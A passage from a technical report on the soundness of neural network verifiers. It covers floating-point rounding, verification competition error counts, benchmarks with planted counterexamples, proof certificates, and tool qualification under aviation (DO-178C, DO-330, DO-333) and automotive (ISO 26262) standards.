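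PyRAT illustrates theoretical soundness. Its developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it maintains "floating-point soundness". *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) explains that this means soundness with respect to real arithmetic. PyRAT allows for its own rounding errors, so its limits contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. The claim doesn't cover rounding in the product that runs the network. The mode that allows for rounding errors works only on ordinary processors, not graphics cards, and users can turn it off to save time, so an assessor would need to know whether it was on.

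Even so, PyRAT offers more than many of its competitors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic for both their own calculations and the network's.

### Testing eight verifiers

To test practical soundness, Szász and colleagues made five versions of a digit-recognition network that each work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 98.11% when the card processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

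They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it proved none of the images robust.

| What triggers the bad behaviour | Environments in which it appeared | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of the two precisions tested | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy test | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
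| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

No verifier was sound in every test. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder test to luck, since those verifiers' methods don't guarantee practical soundness either.

The results on precision are the most worrying, because developers routinely train or verify a network at one precision and run it at another. The hardest test is less worrying, because none of the eight environments added the numbers in an order that triggered the bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover such orders, because it is very hard to list every order a complex environment might use. That requirement is reasonable for a product that runs on many different machines, but too strict for a single aircraft computer with fixed software.

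### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also caused trouble in the 2025 verification competition, whose benchmarks were not designed to depend on hardware. The organisers found that some inputs violated a specification on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) therefore told the entrants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the report would contain two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counts only if it violates the specification on the organisers' machine. The other allows a tolerance of one millionth.

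The tolerance changed the ranking only by moving nnenum ahead of NNV, but other tools also had more incorrect results. In the regular track, the number rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

Neither rule would suit a safety assessment. An assessor might dismiss a counterexample that is real on the product's hardware if the rule allows no tolerance, or accept an input that does not violate the specification on any machine if it does, and so reject a correct proof. Running each counterexample on the product itself would be better. The organisers have asked for discussion of such cases and suggest research into counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

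Most counterexamples probably survive a change of software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated some older competition networks into C code and checked the known counterexamples again. They could no longer reproduce any violation in 2 of the 208 violated cases, so they dropped those two.

### Ordinary networks and altered ones

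Szász and colleagues built their networks to mislead verifiers, and one objection to their experiments is that an honest manufacturer would not do this. Murray's experiments help show how far this objection applies. Their certifier calculates in exact arithmetic, so a false certificate can come only from rounding in the deployed network.

Murray first tested three ordinary networks, for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. In 32-bit arithmetic, a search produced false certificates only for Euclidean radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images.

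The problem is larger at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii up to about 0.009. Changing one pixel value by one level moves the image by only 0.004, so these errors are no longer negligible.

Murray then altered the weights of the three networks, which reduced each one's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the normal radii, a search now found counterexamples to 24 certificates for digits, 204 for clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images that the certifier had passed). These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples. The alterations barely affected the certifier's calculations, so its results did not reveal the problem.

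The objection is therefore fair for a manufacturer that trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, but much weaker for one that buys its network or uses a low-precision chip.

### Adding a safety margin

A verifier can allow for rounding in the product by proving slightly more than the specification requires. Murray's method certifies an image if, for every rival class,

$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon + E.$$

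Here $m(x)$ is the winning class's lead over the rival, and $L$ is an upper limit on how much the exact network's lead can change per unit of distance. $E$ is the safety margin, an upper limit on how much rounding can reduce the lead anywhere in the region.

Limits on rounding error come from classical numerical analysis. If a computer adds $n$ numbers in any order, rounding each result to the nearest available number, the error is at most

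$$\frac{(n-1)\,u}{1-(n-1)\,u}\,\sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-53}$ in double precision. For the sum of 1, 1 and $2^{53}$, this comes to just over 2, which covers the error of 2 in the earlier example. A margin like this can therefore protect against an unknown order of additions without anyone having to find the worst one.

The margin reduces the number of images that Murray's method can certify. These are the results for five of the six networks, in 32-bit arithmetic:

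| Data set | Certified, ignoring the product's rounding | Certified with the margin | Certified with a margin based on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

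For the last column, Murray ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic beforehand and used measurements from those runs to calculate a smaller margin that is still safe. The margin rules out few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it rules out more than half without the measurements and more than a quarter with them.

In 64-bit arithmetic the margin doesn't reduce the number of images the method can certify, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method can't certify any. With $u = 2^{-11}$ and 3,072 inputs, $(n-1)u$ is about 1.5, which makes the denominator in the formula above negative, so the formula gives no usable limit.

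The method takes at most 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes up to a few minutes for each network. The main public alternative for networks of this size is ERAN, whose 32-bit mode verified 90% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% of the images in each of four other sets.

Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, but the theory probably extends to convolutions. It doesn't cover chips that merge several operations into one, or accelerators that work at reduced precision. The detector in a driverless taxi would quite possibly run on such hardware.

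### Using whole numbers

Quantised networks store their weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers and a scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, 0.234 is stored as 2, which stands for 0.2. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of additions no longer matters. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as a solution. Szász and colleagues describe fixed-point arithmetic, which works similarly, as a possible route to practical soundness.

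Quantisation changes the network, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the quantised version. A manufacturer can verify the quantised network directly, but this is not easier in the worst case. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the problem is still NP-complete when the precision is fixed.

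Another option is to verify the original network and prove a limit on how far the quantised network's outputs can differ from the original's. If the winning class leads by at least 0.5 throughout a region, and quantisation changes each score by at most 0.2, the lead is still at least 0.1 and the proof also holds for the quantised network. Such a limit could help an applicant meet EASA's demand that implementation not degrade the trained model.

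In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate such limits for ACAS Xu. They compute one set that contains all the original network's possible outputs and another for the quantised network, then take the difference. For the two smallest radii they tested, their more precise method gave limits about 70–85% narrower on average than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, in 65–80% less time. At larger radii, QEBVerif's limits were narrower. A simpler version of their method was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif and still gave competitive limits. But ACAS Xu's networks are very small, so these results don't show that the method would work for a camera network.

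### Fixing the order of operations

A manufacturer could instead make the product perform every operation in the same order each time. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is then practically sound if it follows that order and accounts for the product's precision and rounding rules. They do not offer a verifier that does this.

This approach would probably make the product slower, because its software could no longer rearrange additions to suit the available cores. A software update that changed the order would also invalidate the proofs. And the manufacturer would have to give the verifier more than the usual ONNX file, which, as Manino and colleagues point out, doesn't necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations.

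If a network has very few inputs, the manufacturer can test every combination of input values. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes making this possible by rounding each input to a limited set of values, then running the product's own implementation on every combination. The answer is exact, and rounding errors in the computation can't invalidate it because the outputs being checked already include them.

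Five inputs with 64 values each have about a billion combinations, and running the network on all of them would take 18 minutes at a million runs per second. With 1,000 values for each input, it would take more than 30 years. The product also has to round its inputs to the tested values, which may make it less accurate.

### Verifying the code

Some software verifiers, which check ordinary programs for errors, can analyse a network's C code with its rounding included. Manino and colleagues illustrate what these tools can find with the SoftSign function, $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases as $x$ increases in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of roughly 15.000003. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for the code.

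Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 cases, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per case. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and reached no conclusion in the rest.

The verifiers did best on individual layers, with 42% correct on average, but stayed below 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC solved the most cases, 371, but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. ESBMC solved 162 without any wrong answers. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 cases but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved only 114, with no wrong answers.

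The benchmark includes 296 cases from the 2022 verification competition, which involve small controllers for tasks such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none. Even a successful proof would cover only the C code, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the compiler and the chip preserve its arithmetic.

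## How often are verifiers wrong, and can their proofs be checked?

In the 2025 verification competition, six of the seven ranked tools were wrong in less than 2% of the cases they answered. This figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and false proofs are easy to miss. A verifier can record its reasoning in a proof certificate so that the proof can be checked, but the competition doesn't require this, and certificates can become impractically large.

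### Why false proofs go unnoticed

If one tool reports "proved" on a hard case and all the others run out of time, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an error in the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

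Ladner and colleagues report a similar result on the same benchmark in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because almost none of its cases have known counterexamples. ACT may use a better method, but it settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN, and it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

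### Logic formulas with known answers

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark starts from 100 logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause has three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". A solution has to satisfy every clause.

Manino turns each formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden layer and two outputs. One construction that matches the benchmark's layer sizes is

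$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\right].$$

Here $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ are the clause's alternatives, each written as $x$ if it requires the variable to be true and $1-x$ if it requires it to be false. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, each unsatisfied clause lowers $y_1$ by 1. The output $y_2$ is zero for such inputs and positive for any others. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ is therefore a solution to the formula, and it counts as a counterexample in the benchmark. If the formula has no solution, the right answer is "proved".

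In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 cases correctly. PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 true properties but made no mistakes. These results are reassuring, but every network in the benchmark has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so a bug in how a verifier handles any other kind of layer would not show up.

### Planting counterexamples

SoundnessBench covers more kinds of network. Zhou and colleagues hide a counterexample in the region that the verifier has to check:

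1. They choose a random input with a random label, then a second point near a corner of the region around it. Every number in the second point differs from the original by at least 98% of the perturbation radius.
2. They train a network to give the wrong label at the second point, by only a small margin, and the right label wherever an attack searches. Fixing one weak spot tends to open another, so the training also reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
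3. They run much stronger attacks on the finished network and keep only the counterexamples that these attacks miss.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks measured, moving a planted counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right label. The regions have radii of 0.2 and 0.5, so a search is very unlikely to find such a small misclassified area. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary cases, so developers can't assume that "proved" is always wrong.

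Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" up to 10 of the 20 false properties for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. These networks used a different step, so the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, for vision transformers and a network with tanh units. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

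Running a second verifier is not a reliable way to confirm a proof, because the two verifiers may share a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did, and they would have given the same wrong answer.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. However, neither proved any of the ordinary cases for the pooling networks, and a tool that always returned "unknown" would also give no false proofs.

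The benchmark also misses smaller errors. Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark revealed it. On four of the networks, the first false proof appeared only when they shrank the tools' bounds by 26–50%, or made branch and bound discard 38–45% of its new cases at each step.

Huan Zhang, one of SoundnessBench's creators, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the competition's version of the benchmark. The original study is more credible because it exposed a bug in the team's own tool. But the team knows how the counterexamples are hidden, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN was the only tool that found all 50. The 2025 competition version also has no average pooling, tanh units or transformers, where the original study found its bugs.

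### Wrong answers in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results in the 2025 regular track under both of the competition's rules for counterexamples, one strict and one with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Answers given | Incorrect, strict rule | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,494 | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,442 | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 1,874 | 2 | 20 |
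| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |

The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A higher tolerance raises the counts because the organisers then accept more counterexamples, and each one they accept makes every "proved" result for the same case an error.

SobolBox has by far the most errors because it doesn't try to prove anything. It runs the network on a well-spread sample of inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. If those satisfy the specification, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

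On the safeNLP benchmark, SobolBox received credit for reporting that 795 of the 1,080 properties hold. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 properties, so at most 433 can hold and at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. The strict rule penalised only 21 of them, presumably because most of the counterexamples passed only with the tolerance. A year later, SobolBox reported far fewer properties as holding and had two incorrect results.

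NNV's errors were all on CIFAR-100, and its probabilistic method may explain them. Most of NeuralSAT's and CORA's errors seem to come from SoundnessBench, where all 50 cases in 2025 had a planted counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these cases as proved, and CORA reported 18. Under the strict rule, both tools received points for these answers, even though α,β-CROWN received points for counterexamples to the same cases.

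α,β-CROWN reported 1,493 proofs without a known error. If these were a random sample and someone would have noticed any mistake, an assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about one proof in 500 is false. Neither assumption holds, so the real assurance is weaker.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule so that a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. If its output breaks the specification only with a tolerance, the tool still gets points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The regular track had these incorrect results:

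| Tool | Incorrect results in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The higher numbers don't necessarily mean that verifiers got worse. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on safeNLP, where it made none in 2025. Both competition reports list the same version of the tool, so the new rule is a more likely cause than a new bug. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI programming tool, had no incorrect results.

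### What a proof certificate contains

A proof certificate lets an assessor check an individual answer without relying on the tool's track record. When the verifier proves a property, it has to record why no counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a way to do this that researchers have built into Marabou. The certificate is a tree of cases, with a list of numbers for each case at the end of a branch.

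The small network from the section on fast verifiers shows how this works. Its output is $y = 2.5 - a - b$, and the specification is that $y$ stays above zero. A counterexample would need $a + b \ge 2.5$. In the case where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the certificate would list these multipliers:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $2.5 \le a + b$ (a counterexample exists) | 1 |
| $a \le 0$ (the first ReLU outputs zero) | 1 |
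| $b \le \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1$ (upper side of the triangle) | 1 |
| $x_1 \le 1$ (input limit) | ½ |
| $-x_2 \le 1$ (input limit) | ½ |

If we multiply each inequality by its number and add them up, every variable cancels and the result is $2.5 \le 2$. This is false, so the case contains no counterexample. The other two cases at the ends of branches lead to the same contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

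A checker can then replay the proof without searching for anything:

1. It builds the inequalities from the network and the specification.
2. It goes through the tree and confirms that each split covers both possibilities, such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$.
3. It confirms any extra limits that the verifier derived along the way, such as the upper side of the triangle.
4. At the end of each branch, it multiplies and adds the inequalities and confirms that the result is a contradiction.

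The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing them as exact fractions, so that the check involves no rounding and the solver doesn't have to be trusted. If a rounding error caused Marabou to produce a false proof, the check would fail at the end of some branch and the user would get a warning.

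### How large certificates can get

Checking one branch takes little computation for a small network. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients in the inequalities and the length of the fractions. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, that means tens of thousands of simple operations. For VGG-16, which performs about 15 billion multiplications per image, one branch could take billions of operations.

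The number of branches is a bigger problem. Twenty undecided ReLUs can need a million branches, and 40 can need a trillion. If each branch of an ACAS Xu proof had 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes each, a million branches would take 8 gigabytes. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains that nobody can promise short certificates for every true property, because a method that always produced them would prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and most researchers expect that they are not.

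One way to shorten a proof is to make it about a smaller network. Suppose the inputs are never negative and the output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.9x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8x_1 + x_2).$$

Neither term can exceed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, so the output is at most $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which has one ReLU instead of two. If the simpler formula stays below 5, so does the original. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) produces a certificate in two parts, which show that the small network's limits also hold for the original and that the small network has the property. Any verifier can do the initial search, and the method attempts a certificate only after the search succeeds. The saving depends on how much the network can shrink before its limits become too loose.

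NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs. However, the 2025 and 2026 competition reports both describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, and Marabou didn't enter either year. Accepting most of the competition's "proved" answers therefore means relying on the tools' reputations.

### What remains to be trusted

A certificate lets users rely on the checker instead of the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed, and proving them correct is usually infeasible. They also note that Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou, so a bug in shared code could affect both the proof and the check.

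The auto_LiRPA bug shows how this could happen. If a verifier misread the step of a pooling layer and passed the resulting inequalities to the checker, the certificate could be valid but for a different network. The checker should therefore read the network file itself, using separately written code. Even then, a person has to check that the specification is right, and the certificate normally doesn't cover rounding in the deployed product.

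Programmers can also prove the checker itself correct. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend functional programming languages, which let programmers write a precise checker and formally verify that it is sound. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a related approach in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It uses a single definition of the network to run it, state its properties and check certificates, which reduces the risk that these steps refer to different networks. The proof does not cover the fast numerical routines that run the network.

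*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects proofs about networks to proofs about the physical systems they control, but leaves importing verifiers' certificates to future work. If those certificates could be imported, a theorem prover such as Isabelle could check the whole argument, including the part about the network.

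Some researchers instead verify the verifier itself. Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this for their robustness certifier, which uses a much simpler method than branch and bound. Davis, Sha and colleagues did it for one part of VERAPAK, a larger verifier, in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026). They modelled the algorithm that divides a region into smaller ones in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it always finishes and works correctly. This should rule out errors like the discarded cases in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But VERAPAK passes each small region to a separate, interchangeable routine, and a bug in that routine could still produce a false proof.

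## What would it take to qualify a verifier for certification?

A company that wants a verifier's proofs to replace tests must first show that the verifier's output can be trusted, a process called tool qualification. In aviation, the formal requirements are fairly modest for the networks that regulators will currently consider. It is harder to show that the verifier's method is sound for the network on the aircraft. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have qualified a neural network verifier or submitted one for qualification.

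### Missing an error and inserting one

Under DO-330, the aviation standard on tool qualification, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output (quoted by Lawford in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*). ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars.

A verifier can return "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". Only "proved" needs this kind of trust, since engineers can check a counterexample directly and an "unknown" doesn't replace any tests.

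Both industries also consider what a tool's mistake could do. An error in a program that converts a trained network into aircraft code goes straight into the product. A verifier's error leaves the network unchanged, so it does harm only if the network already breaks the property and every other check misses the problem. If 2% of regions contained a counterexample and the verifier wrongly reported "proved" for 1% of those, 0.02% of all regions would have a false proof.

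### The aviation rules

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts tools by three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the company also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing other verification or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the company claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

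The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5:

| Type of tool | Software at level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and replaces other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error, and replaces only its own check (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

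Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that criterion 2 is stricter at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks to catch errors, and a claim under criterion 2 removes one of them.

TQL-5 has 14 objectives, according to Lawford's slides. Six cover the tool's operational requirements and installation, four cover dealings with the certification authority, two cover configuration management, and two cover quality assurance. TQL-4 adds 24 more. At TQL-5 a company mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs. At TQL-4 it also needs requirements that describe everything the tool does, evidence that the tool meets them, and more detail about the tool's architecture.

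A qualification applies to one project only. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* recommends calling a vendor's tool "qualifiable" because some qualification objectives depend on where and how a project uses it.

### What DO-333 adds

DO-330 covers the tool, and DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers the method behind it. Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, describe soundness as DO-333's key criterion. The applicant must justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. AdaCore advises documenting this justification in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and giving it to the authorities early.

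This rules out SobolBox, which only samples inputs, and probably NNV's probabilistic mode. The rest of NNV could still be a candidate, since Lawford notes that the standards allow a company to qualify only some of a tool's features.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) says that the applicant must also know, understand and justify every assumption behind a proof. If the proof is about source code, the applicant has to show that the property still holds in the executable program. A neural network verifier usually analyses an ONNX file in exact arithmetic, which is even further from the executable. A published theorem that bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic would not be enough, so the applicant would need a margin for rounding or another method for extending the proof to the deployed network.

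DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace most tests of the executable, except those that show it is compatible with the target computer. It also replaces structural coverage with four activities. The applicant shows that:

- the proofs cover every requirement;
- the requirements specify an output for all input conditions;
- data flows only where the design intends;
- no code lacks a requirement.

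These activities don't suit neural networks well. Local robustness specifications don't define the correct output for inputs outside their regions, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A company would therefore do better to claim that proofs replace some of its robustness tests, not all of its testing.

### A worked case at level C

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's weight from 12 sensor readings and performs a level C function. The engineers had planned 5,000 robustness tests with slightly disturbed readings. Instead, they divide the relevant readings into 1,000 boxes and use a verifier to try to prove that sensor errors within tolerance never move the estimate by more than 2%. The verifier returns "proved" for 940 boxes and "unknown" for 60. The engineers want to drop the tests for the 940 proved boxes and keep the rest.

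Criterion 2 is the safer classification, because the verifier analyses the trained network but the dropped tests would have run the aircraft's software. In a similar example from Lawford, a company proves that code meets its low-level requirements and then skips the unit tests. An applicant could argue for criterion 3 if the proofs replaced only tests of the trained network. At level C the choice makes no difference, because both criteria lead to TQL-5.

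The company would owe this evidence:

| Evidence | Contents for the weight estimator |
|---|---|
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | Which tests the proofs replace, why TQL-5 applies and why the method is sound |
| Tool operational requirements | The layers and properties the verifier must handle, the permitted settings and the conditions for returning "proved" |
| Installation report | The verifier's version, the computer, and its libraries and drivers |
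| Test cases, procedures and results | True and false properties with known answers, run on that computer |
| Configuration management records | The exact versions of the verifier, its settings and its test files |
| Quality assurance records | Confirmation that the engineers followed the plan and used the verifier as described |

Pothon adds that the company has to review whether the operational requirements are complete enough for the credit it claims. A requirement that the verifier "analyse ReLU networks" would be too vague, because a verifier could meet it and still wrongly report "proved".

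SoundnessBench has 206 hidden counterexamples, so it would be a useful source of false properties. If a verifier proved none of them, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that it wrongly proves at most about 1.4% of false properties of that kind. But the company would also need tests that resemble its own network, especially if the network has layers that the benchmark lacks.

*Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how the French research institute Inria prepared a qualification package for Alt-Ergo, a solver that Airbus wanted to use in verifying C code for the A350. Alt-Ergo has only about 10,000 lines of code. Preparing the package took two to three person-months, and it included a 65-page description of the qualified parts and about 600 tests. Inria disabled every feature that the package didn't cover, and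 any later version would need a new qualification.

If regulators eventually allow networks at levels A and B, the same use of a verifier would require TQL-4. According to Pothon, a company whose supplier cannot provide the extra documents can either produce the missing evidence itself or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what the tool checks directly.

### A worked case under ISO 26262

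In ISO 26262-8, the required confidence in a tool depends on two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the manufacturer can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the process would prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

A tool rated TI1 or TD1 has tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3. Siemens explains that TCL3 means the least confidence in the tool.

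Suppose a manufacturer uses a neural network to estimate the charge of a car battery and rates this function at ASIL C. A verifier proves that the estimate stays above a stated value for certain ranges of voltage, temperature and current, so the manufacturer drops some of its robustness tests. The verifier could miss an error, so its impact is TI2. If nobody checks the proofs, its error detection is TD3 and its confidence level is TCL3.

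The recommended qualification methods depend on the confidence level and the ASIL. The toolmaker TASKING summarises them:

| Method | ASIL A or B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
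| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development under a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

For the battery network, validation is the realistic choice. It would involve much the same tests as in the aviation case. The manufacturer would document the work in two reports, one classifying the tool and one covering its qualification. The alternative is to develop the tool under a safety standard. This is awkward because no safety standard fully applies to software tools, as TÜV SÜD notes, so a developer has to select the relevant requirements from one.

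The manufacturer could also improve error detection by running strong attacks in every proved region. It might then be able to argue for TD2, although attacks can miss well-hidden counterexamples. That would put the verifier at TCL2, but the highly recommended methods would be harder for a research tool to satisfy. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, confidence from use requires previous use for the same purpose, in comparable cases and under similar conditions. Good competition results on image classifiers would therefore provide little evidence of the verifier's reliability on a battery network. Evaluating the development process means comparing it with a recognised standard, which few university projects would have followed.

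Checking every proof independently could justify TD1, in which case the verifier would need no qualification. DO-330 also requires no qualification if somebody verifies the tool's output, but it has no equivalent of TD2 for partial checks.

Running two verifiers and accepting only the answers they agree on might seem to meet this condition. Lawford concludes that a literal reading of DO-330 and ISO 26262 would not require either tool to be qualified, though any program that prepares the input for both would still need qualification. Pothon discusses in *Dissimilar tools* whether such a pair could justify a different qualification level. An assessor should ask what code the two tools share, because a bug in auto_LiRPA affected both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

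### How research verifiers compare

Some commercial analysis tools come with much of the paperwork needed for qualification. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a kit with plans, operational requirements, automated tests and, where applicable, references on the soundness of formal methods. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* describes a safety manual for Astrée, a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors in C code. Research verifiers usually come with academic papers and a code repository, so a company using one would have to write most of the paperwork itself.

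The company's requirements for the verifier have to define what "proved" means, but the ONNX format has no formal semantics. The company could restrict the verifier to a few simple operations, such as fully connected layers and ReLUs, and define what those compute itself. This would be much easier for the weight estimator than for a camera network.

Developers often change their verifiers for the yearly competition. A company can freeze one version, but it must then watch for bugs that the developers discover later. A company that had frozen a version of α,β-CROWN before the auto_LiRPA fix would have kept the pooling bug. The competition reports help by listing incorrect results, but a total doesn't identify the cause of each error or the versions it affects.

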